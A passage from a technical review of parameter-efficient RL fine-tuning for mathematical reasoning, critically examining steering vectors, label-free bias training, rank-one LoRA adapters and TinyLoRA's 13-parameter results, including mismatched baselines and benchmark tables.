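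Sinii and colleagues claim in their abstract that vectors match full RL tuning, and this holds for six of these seven models. The exception is the Llama model without instruction tuning, which also did worse with vectors than with full fine-tuning in three of its four early comparisons.

Training vectors also requires much less data transfer and memory than training the full model. After every RL step, the trainer must send updated parameters to the machines that generate solutions. Over a whole run on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these transfers took 22 seconds for the vectors and 28 minutes for the full model. The optimiser's state took up 128 kilobytes for the vectors, compared with 7.5 gigabytes for the full model.

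### Two baselines for the same model

The size of these gains depends heavily on whether the base model samples at temperature 1, as it does in training, or decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the follow-up from February 2026, Sinii and colleagues report averages over the six benchmarks under both methods. They also trained a vector at each layer in a separate run.

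| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sampled | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Penultimate layer only | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
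| Last layer only | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

The greedy result for Llama's all-layer vectors is probably a copy of the sampled result, because the two match on every benchmark, including the error margins.

Full fine-tuning adds 29.5 points to Qwen and 14.7 to Llama when the base and fine-tuned models both sample, and 21.2 and 6.9 when both decode greedily. Switching the base model from sampling to greedy decoding adds 10.5 points to Qwen and 9.8 to Llama, about a third of the sampled gain for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. Much of Llama's gain from RL therefore appears to come from putting more probability on tokens the base model already ranked first.

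The choice of decoding method matters little for Qwen's full set of vectors, which recovers 97% of the gain under sampling and 84% under greedy decoding. It matters far more for a weak intervention such as Llama's last-layer vector, which recovers 20% of the gain if the steered and base models both sample and about 1% if both decode greedily. The steered Llama with sampling scores 6.8 points lower than the base model with greedy decoding.

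The poster appears to mix greedy and sampled scores. Its base scores for these two models, 24.8 and 21.7, are close to the greedy scores here, while its scores with vectors, 43.3 and 26.1, are close to the sampled ones. Mixing them understates the gains of every trained model, so it doesn't favor the vectors in particular, but it makes the recovery figures in the poster's table less reliable than they appear.

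A single vector seems to improve the model's solutions without raising their probability enough. Qwen's layer-15 vector scores 43.9 with greedy decoding, more than the vectors at all layers, but only 39.2 with sampling. The all-layer set scores equally well with both methods. Sinii and colleagues explain that one vector does not lower the entropy of the next-token distribution enough, so sampling still picks bad tokens.

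Steering vectors work about equally well at most layers. In Qwen, sampled scores lie between 35 and 40 at every layer except 23, 24 and 27, counting from 0. Layers 23 and 24 reach only about 21. Sinii and colleagues traced these low scores to the normalisation at the entrance of layer 25, because a vector trained just after that step did nearly as well as one trained at layer 25. So a steering vector can fail at a layer because of what the next layer does to it.

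### A push towards the opening word

The early version used the logit lens to interpret the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Sinii and colleagues took the 50 tokens closest to each vector and asked OpenAI's o3 model to group them by topic. The layer-2 vector aligned with programming terms and names of people and places, the layer-17 vector with words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the layer-30 vector with connectives such as "because" and "therefore". They interpreted this as a progression from setting up a problem to checking steps and joining statements. The logit lens may be less reliable for the layer-2 vector, because nearly thirty layers transform it before it reaches the output matrix. The topics are also limited evidence, because a model asked to find topics in a list of tokens will usually find some.

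At the last layer the logit lens is on firmer ground, since only a final normalisation and the output matrix come afterwards. If we ignore the normalisation, a last-layer vector s raises the logit of token v by

u_v · s

where u_v is that token's row of the output matrix. The increase is the same at every position. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token most similar to the vector was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37.

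The vector's effect on a token's probability depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "To" by 2 relative to every other token, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. A 20% chance of "To" then becomes about 65%, while a 0.01% chance becomes only 0.07%. A constant increase in the logit therefore matters mainly where "To" was already a reasonable choice, which in a solution is usually the first word. Sinii and colleagues measured the changes in probability on 1,000 DeepScaleR prompts and found the largest increases for "To" at the first generated token.

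To test whether the opening word alone could explain the gain, they appended "To" to each prompt and let the unmodified base model continue. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points under both decoding methods, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This was over a third of the gain from full fine-tuning under sampling and about half under greedy decoding. A good part of this model's benchmark improvement therefore comes from starting the answer in the right way, though this does not make the rest of the training trivial.

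The result is weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector has a cosine similarity of at most 0.12 with any token, and the closest are "final" and "Step". The vector mainly promotes "Step" as the first word, and adding "Step" to the prompt helped the base model under both decoding methods. With greedy decoding, the prefix improved accuracy more than the vector did, though the vector's own gain was only 0.1 points. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps because it remains active after the first word. Vectors trained on a different set of problems, open-s1, again promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

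### The penultimate vector and the last MLP

A vector at the penultimate layer passes through one more block of attention and one more MLP before it reaches the output. In Qwen it scores 36.9 with sampling, 7.5 points more than the last-layer vector, so the last layer must turn it into something more useful than a preference for opening words. Sinii and colleagues located the useful step by inserting the trained vector at different points:

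| Where the vector enters the last layer | What can respond to it | Result in Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before attention | attention, MLP and output | the full gain |
| Between attention and MLP | MLP and output | over half of the gain |
| After the MLP | output only | about the level of the last-layer vector |

The MLP accounts for much of the difference. To find the source of the rest, the researchers let one attention projection at a time receive the vector. Queries and keys made little difference, so the vector does not work by changing which tokens the heads attend to. The value projection of one head accounted for the rest. A constant added to a head's values comes out as a constant, so the MLP again receives a fixed vector. This argument omits the normalisation before attention, which would make the vector vary somewhat between tokens.

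A vector trained directly between attention and the MLP scored 38.8, slightly higher than the original vector. Sinii and colleagues take this as further evidence that the original bypasses attention. The result shows that a gain of this size does not require attention, but two vectors could reach similar scores through different mechanisms, so the insertion tests are better evidence about the original.

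Attention may play a larger role in Llama. Inserting the penultimate-layer vector after attention kept about 70% of its gain. No single projection or whole head accounted for the rest, though several heads may contribute together. However, a vector trained at that position scored 19.9, close to the original's 20.1.

In examples from Qwen, the vector between attention and MLP still promoted "To" as the first word. In the middle of a sentence, it also favoured "calculations" over "solution", which Sinii and colleagues suggest may keep the model from finishing too early. It also favoured new lines or Python comment markers over continuing the sentence. These are individual cases, and the paper does not test how much each preference contributes to accuracy.

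### How a constant shift changes between layers

The shift produced by a steering vector is constant only at the layer where the vector is added. To measure how much the shift varies after that, Sinii and colleagues subtracted the unsteered model's hidden state from the steered model's at every later layer. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each shift and the mean shift.

In Qwen, the shift from a vector at layer 0 has a similarity of 0.96 one layer later, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.31 at layer 25, then rises to 0.57 at the output. In Llama, the corresponding shift falls faster, to 0.24 at layer 11, and also ends at 0.57. If all shifts had the same length, the constant's share from the previous section would be the square of the average similarity. The constant part of Qwen's layer-0 shift would then fall to about 10% by layer 25 and recover to about a third at the output.

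A vector trained at an early layer does not seem to work simply by reproducing the vector trained for a later one. When the shift from layer 14 reaches layer 20, its similarity to the vector trained for layer 20 is only 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the vector trained for layer 15. Vectors with low similarity can still have the same effect, but vectors forced to be orthogonal to the trained ones did worse, which suggests that direction matters.

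Sinii and colleagues conclude that training finds different mechanisms at different layers. In Qwen, however, vectors that start in different directions mostly push the output in a similar direction on average. The average final shifts from any two layers before the last have a similarity of at least 0.75, though they form two groups, layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. Only the last-layer vector differs substantially, with a similarity of around 0.21. The other vectors may use different intermediate computations to reach a common result.

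### Transfer between related models

If fine-tuning leaves a model's internal directions mostly in place, a vector trained in one model should also work in related models. Sinii and colleagues moved complete sets of vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, at two sizes, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They report each result as a share of the gain the receiving model gets from vectors trained in it.

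Thirteen of the 14 transfers gave some gain, but as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors, this ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, and only four transfers exceeded a half. The best was from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vectors raised the base Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.0 to 30.0 points, a share of 0.74. Transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a share of 0.32. These results fit partly shared directions better than the paper's claim that the directions are largely preserved.

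The failed transfer was from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a share of −0.34. Accuracy dropped only slightly, from 35.8 to 34.8. The share looks large because the instruction-tuned model was already good at these problems and its own vectors added just 3.1 points.

How well steering vectors transferred between Llama models depended on the prompt format. With the plain-text template that the base model had trained on, the base model's vectors raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 3.3 to 17.0, which was 74% of the gain from its own vectors. With a chat template that suited the instruction-tuned model better, it scored 11.8 without the vectors and 11.7 with them. The gain with the plain-text template may therefore have come mostly from repairing the harm done by an unfamiliar format.

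### Training without answers

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) also removed the correct answers from training. They trained a bias on every MLP output projection of a Qwen2.5 model, a total of 100,352 parameters. In Qwen2.5, these biases are exactly the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues used.

The model generates 32 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as a pseudo-label. Solutions that agree with it receive a reward of +1 and the others −1, whether or not the majority is right.

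This can work if the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Let Δ be its probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer, K the number of possible answers, and G the number of solutions. If Δ is positive, then

P(pseudo-label is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

With ten possible answers, 64 solutions and a margin of 0.5, the bound is 0.3%. With a margin of 0.1, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, generating more solutions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

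To isolate the effect of the labels, Vakada and colleagues compared training on pseudo-labels with training on correct answers, keeping all other settings the same, for both the biases and full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. All results except the vote use greedy decoding, and results for trained models are averages over three runs.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
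| Untrained model | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained model, majority vote | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Biases, pseudo-labels | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Biases, correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, pseudo-labels | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

Training the biases on correct answers gave no advantage over pseudo-labels, which scored 1.2 points higher on the first model, within the variation between runs, and 2.2 points higher on the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone provides most of the gain, so the biases mainly help the model give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by a vote. On the mathematical model, the biases produce a much larger gain than voting does.

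Full fine-tuning did benefit from correct answers, by 10.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Vakada and colleagues attribute this to noise in that model's pseudo-labels. But the experiments trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so a model with 7.6 billion trainable parameters could also have memorised some of the answers. Memorisation explains at most a small part of the biases' gains, because they also raised accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems, from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the mathematical model.

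In a second comparison, Vakada and colleagues reproduced the training recipe of Sinii and colleagues with 40,000 labelled DeepScaleR problems, then tested the resulting vectors on Qwen2.5-7B under the same conditions as a label-free set of biases. The labelled vectors reached 75.6% on MATH-500 and the label-free ones 72.0%, from a baseline of 46.8%. Here the data and the RL algorithm also differed, so the 3.6-point gap does not isolate the effect of labels. The two sets mostly corrected the model's answers to the same problems, although their overall cosine similarity was only 0.17.

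Rewarding the majority answer can also reinforce a bad habit. Vakada and colleagues applied the method to questions about images, including MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.4%. But 49 of the benchmark's questions ask about the age gap between two people in a photograph, and in the run they inspected, the trained model answered 0 to every one. The untrained model had mostly replied that it could not tell. Once most of the sampled answers were 0, the reward reinforced that answer.

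### Why the same number of parameters can do more or less

Training a bias at a single layer worked much better at some layers than at others, although each bias has the same 3,584 numbers. Vakada and colleagues explain this through the part of the full gradient that a restricted method can use. Let g be the gradient of the RL objective with respect to everything one might train, and Pg its projection onto the parameters one does train. For a small enough step size η, one step improves the objective by at least

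(η/2) |Pg|²

The number of trainable parameters does not appear in the bound. For an output bias, Pg is the sum over all tokens of the gradients at the point where the bias is added, so it is large when many tokens have gradients in similar directions. Across nine layers, the ranking by |Pg|² before training nearly matched the ranking by accuracy after training, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The bound covers a single small step and the runs took 200, so it did not guarantee such a close match. The sample was also small, with nine layers and one batch of 16 problems.

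Other kinds of update with the same number of parameters gave worse results on most tests. Rank-one adapters on the query matrices of 14 layers, again with 100,352 parameters, reached 69.3% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B and 78.8% with the mathematical model, compared with 76.7% and 79.5% for the biases. Query updates redirect attention instead of adding a fixed direction, so the adapters and biases differ in the kind of effect they have as well as in rank.

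Vakada and colleagues got even worse results with a closer relative of the steering vector. They added (a·h)b to the residual stream h after each of 14 layers, so the direction b is fixed but its gain depends on the token. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reached 73.9% at its best point in training but averaged 67.0% at the end, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points over three runs. The constant biases did not collapse in this way. However, the learning rate was the same as for the biases, which may be too high for a product of two trained vectors. The instability is therefore weak evidence that a constant is better, though it is a reason to tune a variable gain more carefully.

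## Rank-one adapters that recover reasoning performance

One constant vector per layer can raise a model's math scores considerably. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) studies a larger update whose strength varies from token to token. The update consists of a rank-one adapter on every MLP and attention matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

They trained the adapters by SFT on 1,000 problems with worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. R1 had learned to reason largely through RL, but the adapters only learned to predict R1's text, so this experiment doesn't test what a rank-one adapter can learn from rewards.

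| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The recovery figures are rough because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the three models solved 7, 15 and 18 of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, full fine-tuning beat the adapters by two questions.

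### Why 448 components are not one direction

The model has 64 layers, each with three MLP matrices and four attention matrices, so the adapter has 192 MLP components and 256 attention components. Together, these components have about 8.4 million parameters, less than 0.03% of the model. Each has its own input vector a, output vector b and gain. "Rank one" describes the change to each matrix, but the change to the network as a whole can be far more complicated.

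Only 128 of the 448 components, those on the output projections of attention and the MLP, add a fixed vector with a variable gain to the residual stream. Of the others, 128 act on queries and keys, 64 on values, and 128 inside the MLP, which computes

W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the normalised input, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-one update to W_up adds

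(a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b)

to the output. The factor σ(W_gate x) reweights the entries of b differently for each token, so the direction of the shift varies as well as its size. An update to W_gate acts inside σ, and its effect on the output need not even be proportional to the gain.

The 128 components that write fixed directions do so at different depths, each with its own gain. Their direct contributions to the residual stream can therefore span up to 128 dimensions.

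### Gains as detectors

A component's gain is one number per token, so Ward and colleagues treated each component as a detector. They recorded the gains over the training text and collected the 64 passages in which each component was most active. GPT-5-mini then described what the passages had in common and judged whether they fitted a single clear concept. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to numbers that mark positions in molecules. These examples are hand-picked, and only 22% of the components got the clearest rating.

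For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to 60 neurons (inner units) from each MLP of the unmodified model. The neurons represented single concepts about as often as the adapter components did, but the components responded more to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument. The researchers used the same text for both groups, so the mathematical content of the training data doesn't explain this difference. Random directions in the same activations would have been a useful second baseline, since some of them might also correspond to recognisable concepts.

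Ward and colleagues then looked for patterns across components by applying a sparse autoencoder to the vector of all 448 gains at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each input vector from only a few of them. This one had eight times as many features as gains, with about 16 active per token. Roughly 2,000 features remained after the researchers removed the inactive ones, and GPT-5-mini gave 62% of these the clearest rating. Some responded to "Hmm", to "is" in mathematical definitions, or to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

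A feature for the sphere formula may reveal more about the text than about how the adapter improves reasoning. The gains are linear functions of the base model's activations, which already contain much information about formulas and words. An autoencoder could recover that information from the 448 gains whether or not the adapter used it. The labels also describe only when a component is active, not its effect, which depends on b and the rest of the network.

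Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained autoencoders on the shifts that adapters cause in Gemma 2 9B, instead of on the gains. On average, a feature of these shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with its closest match among the base model's features. Each feature had 16,384 possible matches in 3,584 dimensions, and the best of that many random directions would also have a similarity of about 0.07. The paper instead uses a baseline near zero, which is the expected value for random directions without picking the closest. The result therefore doesn't show whether the features are new to the model or the autoencoder learned them badly.

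### Removing parts of the adapter

Ward and colleagues also removed components one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The largest effects came from layers 44 to 46 and layer 62. MLP components had larger effects than attention components. The components on W_gate, which don't add a fixed direction to the residual stream, had the strongest effect on average.

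They then removed all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters and ran the benchmarks again.

| Benchmark | Base model | All adapters | Without attention adapters | Without MLP adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

The MLP adapters clearly contribute more than the attention adapters on the mathematics tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the two ablations differ by two questions, and either one removes most of the gain. The two groups were trained together, so each may depend on the other. That could explain why the model does worse than the base model on AIME when it keeps only the attention adapters. It also means the table doesn't show how well either group would have done if trained alone.

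### The inconclusive steering test

If the labels describe what the components do, adding a component's direction to the activations should produce the matching behaviour. Ward and colleagues tried this with the extracted directions, and the results were inconclusive. They report informally that visible effects needed more than 50 times the normal activation magnitude, and that the model then tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words.

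A weak effect at normal strength is expected if the improvement comes from hundreds of components acting together, each at the right tokens. The backtracking is harder to interpret because, at 50 times the usual magnitude, the activations are probably far outside the range that later layers normally handle, and a model trained to imitate R1 might write "Wait" in response to many kinds of disturbance.

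Calling the whole adapter a set of steering vectors is therefore misleading. The description fits the 128 output components if we allow the gain to vary, but the steering test gives no good evidence that any one of them controls an identifiable part of reasoning. We also don't know how much of the recovered performance would remain if the gains were constant. Replacing every gain with its average and rerunning the benchmarks would test this directly.

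Constant vectors can improve reasoning despite the failed check, since Sinii and colleagues trained some that did. They optimised the vectors as constants, whereas Ward and colleagues took directions trained with variable gains and applied them as constants.

### Rank-one adapters trained by RL

In the 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH with a basic policy-gradient method, the same kind of RL that Sinii and colleagues used. They varied the LoRA rank and searched for the best learning rate in each setting. Even at rank one, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL.

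They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B on the DeepMath problems. With the best learning rate for each setting, learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical. Results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were also similar, and both kinds of training led to longer solutions with backtracking and self-checking.

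The search over learning rates matters here because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In separate training runs, adapters on the MLPs alone did about as well as adapters on every matrix, while adapters on attention alone did worse, even when the parameter counts matched. This fits Ward and colleagues' ablations. Removing the attention adapters in those ablations reduced performance somewhat, but these results suggest they might not have been necessary if the MLP adapters had been trained without them.

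### How much information RL supplies

Thinking Machines Lab had expected small adapters to be enough because policy-gradient RL learns little from each solution. The update from one solution is G = S · Adv, the gradient of its log-probability times its advantage. Given the current model and the training so far, S doesn't depend on the unknown reward function R. All the information about R comes through the advantage, so

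I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log B

where I is mutual information, H is entropy and B is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, this is about one bit per solution, however long the solution is. Supervised training can supply about one bit per token.

The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each. At one bit per solution, that gives at most 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, far more than it needs.

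An adapter with room for 320,000 bits may still not be expressive enough to represent the change in behaviour that earns reward, or gradient descent may fail to find that change. The count also doesn't set a lower limit on the size of the update, and much smaller adapters than these have worked.

By the same rough count, Ward and colleagues' adapter was not especially small for its supervised task. Its 8.4 million parameters could store about 17 million bits, and the dataset has about 10 million tokens, or 10 million bits at one bit per token. Thinking Machines Lab found that on larger supervised datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, and that lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner.

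### Replications and failures

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, describes training a rank-one adapter for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with 500 steps of RL. The average training reward followed the curve for full fine-tuning, but the guide gives no scores on new problems for this run.

Kazakov and Javat (2026) provide a stronger replication in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems, and a rank-one adapter reached 79.3% accuracy, level with rank four and ahead of full fine-tuning at 77.3%. The lead over full fine-tuning means little, because repeating full fine-tuning with other random seeds gave 77.7% and 64.5%. At ranks 128 and 256, accuracy collapsed to 4.7% and 2.3%. A rank-256 adapter can represent every rank-one update, so lack of expressiveness can't be the cause. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such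 collapse at rank 128 on the same base model, so the training recipe probably matters. Kazakov and Javat's recipe also failed on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best LoRA scored only 2.7%.

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found no average improvement from rank-one adapters. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on R1's solutions, which averaged 40.5%. The average was still 40.5% with rank one, but rose to 42.5% with rank 32 and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. They conclude that RL needs a minimum level of expressiveness that rank one doesn't provide.

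But the averages don't match the six benchmark scores in the same tables. The plain means are 36.6% for the starting model, 34.5% for rank one, 36.6% for rank 32 and 38.8% for full fine-tuning. On these figures, rank one does look worse, but rank 32 gained nothing and full fine-tuning added only about two points. The main comparison also used one learning rate for every method. Because full fine-tuning gained so little, the experiment is a weak test of how much of that gain a rank-one adapter can recover.

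A higher rank sometimes helps when training time is short. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) found that, with a 24-hour training budget, rank 256 learned better than lower ranks on two 1.5-billion-parameter models but was unstable on two others. The comparison included no ranks below eight.

### Similar scores from different updates

A rank-one adapter can match the performance of full fine-tuning without learning the same update. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the reasoning gains from full RL were concentrated in the largest singular component of each weight matrix's change. This component is a rank-one matrix, so one might expect a rank-one adapter to learn it.

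Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared the two directly and found a cosine similarity near zero. For two rank-one matrices, however, the similarity is a product:

cos(b aᵀ, u vᵀ) = cos(b, u) · cos(a, v)

The matrices can therefore look unrelated because their input vectors differ, even if their output vectors partly agree. Ye and colleagues found closer agreement on the output side, so the adapter and the full update may push activations in somewhat similar directions but respond to different features of the text.

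The largest component also leaves out other effects of training. When Ye and colleagues kept only this component in several RL-trained models and scaled it up to the size of the full update, scores outside mathematics usually fell. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "rank one" in a different sense in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. They flattened each matrix's changes during training into vectors and found that a single line through the space of these vectors preserved nearly all of the gain on MATH. A point on that line, reshaped into a matrix, can have any rank. This result describes the path of training over time, so it doesn't imply that a rank-one adapter would be enough.

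Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to use more directions when the adapter's rank allows it. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank-16 adapters became more concentrated in a few directions under RL at every learning rate. Under SFT they spread out at moderate learning rates, which gave the best results for models that benefited from SFT. Ward and colleagues imposed the rank-one constraint on their update, so its success doesn't show that unrestricted SFT would have settled on one direction per matrix.

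On some supervised tasks, much larger adapters have still performed worse than full fine-tuning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on conversations that follow multi-step procedures, such as handling insurance claims. An AI judge scored task success on the insurance conversations at 2.10 for rank-128 LoRA and 4.47 for full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 narrowed the average gap with full fine-tuning only from 2.17 to 1.93. The paper attributes the failure to low rank, but quadrupling the adapter's parameters helped so little that other causes, such as the learning rate, may be involved.

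## Reasoning gains from thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after RL trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes), far fewer than the 3 million in Thinking Machines Lab's rank-one adapters. However, those 13 parameters change nearly every matrix in the model, and the reported gain is measured from a starting score that looks too low.

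### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

A LoRA has to train whole vectors, each with thousands of entries. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, takes its vectors from the weight matrix instead. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, strongest first:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Piece i measures the input along v_i and outputs u_i with strength σ_i. LoRA-XS freezes the r strongest pieces and trains a small r × r matrix R, which sets how much of each input direction goes to each output direction:

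W → W + UΣRVᵀ

U holds the r output directions, V holds the r input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. LoRA-XS trains r² numbers per matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so LoRA-XS needs at least 196 trained numbers, even when r = 1.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, gets below that number in two steps. It builds R from fixed random matrices P and trains only the coefficients c:

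R = c₁P₁ + … + cₙPₙ

It also lets several matrices share the same coefficients. The main experiments use r = 2. The total of 13 trained parameters is consistent with dividing the 196 matrices into groups of 16, with a smaller last group, and training one coefficient per group. Sharing between matrices at similar depths worked better than sharing between matrices of the same type.

Suppose two matrices share a single coefficient, c = 0.1. The first has strengths 4 and 2, and its random matrix P has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2). For an input with components (1, 3) along v₁ and v₂, the update adds

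0.1 × (4 × 1, 2 × 5) = (0.4, 1)

along u₁ and u₂. For an input with components (2, −1), it adds (0.8, −0.8). The two shifts point in different directions, so the update has rank two and is nothing like a constant. The second matrix has its own directions, strengths 3 and 1, and a P with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). An input with components (1, 3) there gets a shift of (1.8, 0.1). Doubling c doubles both updates.

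In the real model, 13 coefficients control 196 rank-two updates at once, including updates to the query and key matrices. So although TinyLoRA trains very few parameters, its overall update is not rank one, and it is not a steering vector.

According to *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), LoRA-XS at r = 2 can move in 784 dimensions, while TinyLoRA with 13 coefficients can move only in a 13-dimensional slice of that space, which the random matrices fix before training starts. The 26 bytes of trained coefficients define an update only in combination with this slice. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran the singular value decomposition on different GPU models, the results for most pairs of GPUs had opposite signs for 7–15% of the singular vectors they checked, and flipped signs make the same coefficients produce a different update.

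### Two starting scores for one model

In the first experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, using either SFT on the dataset's solutions or GRPO, a common form of RL. They report that the model scored 76% before training.

| | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL | 91% | 95% |
| SFT | 83% | 84% |

In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained Instruct model at 88.2% on GSM8K, but that score belongs to the base Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction tuning. They took it from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL on ten base models. All six untrained scores they list for the Instruct model match that study's row for the base model. Kulkarni and colleagues measured almost the same GSM8K score, 88.0%, for the base model with greedy decoding.

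The 76% is Morris and colleagues' own figure, and they don't explain it. It is far below other measurements of the Instruct model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6%, and Kulkarni and colleagues found 90.9% with sampling and 91.7% with greedy decoding.

The test set-up is the most likely cause. In the student project *Qwen2.5-7B Positional Reasoning*, Niarfe got 75.8% from the same untrained model after leaving out the chat template and compressing the weights to four bits. The scores in Morris and colleagues' smaller GSM8K experiments also look too low. Their Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 74% after training 100 parameters, while the technical report gives 86.7% for that model with no further training. The baseline could also be mislabelled, since they list the same score, 76.0%, elsewhere for the untrained 3B model.

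Either way, the 7B model scores about 91%, the headline result, without this training when the test is suitable. Most of the 15-point gain from 13 parameters was therefore probably not a gain in mathematical ability. If the set-up was at fault, RL may have taught the model to answer in the expected form, much as Sinii and colleagues' vectors corrected for the harm done by an unfamiliar prompt. The Kaitchup's newsletter article *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* describes the gain as a rise from about 88% to 91%, but even that comparison starts from the base model's score.

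The 95% score with 120 parameters is harder to dismiss, because it is 3 to 4 points above the untrained scores measured elsewhere. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran RL with 1 to 16 TinyLoRA parameters, the Instruct model's GSM8K accuracy never rose by more than 0.4 points. However, they trained on harder problems from MATH and shared the coefficients differently.

### The six benchmarks

The second experiment used 8,523 of the harder MATH problems for training and six benchmarks for testing. The table below also includes Kulkarni and colleagues' scores for the untrained Instruct model.

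| Qwen2.5-7B model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, untrained (Zeng) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| Instruct, untrained, sampled (Kulkarni) | 90.9 | 72.1 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 9.2 | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| Instruct, untrained, greedy (Kulkarni) | 91.7 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
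| Instruct, 13 parameters (Morris) | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| Instruct, 196 parameters (Morris) | 92.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 38.8 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
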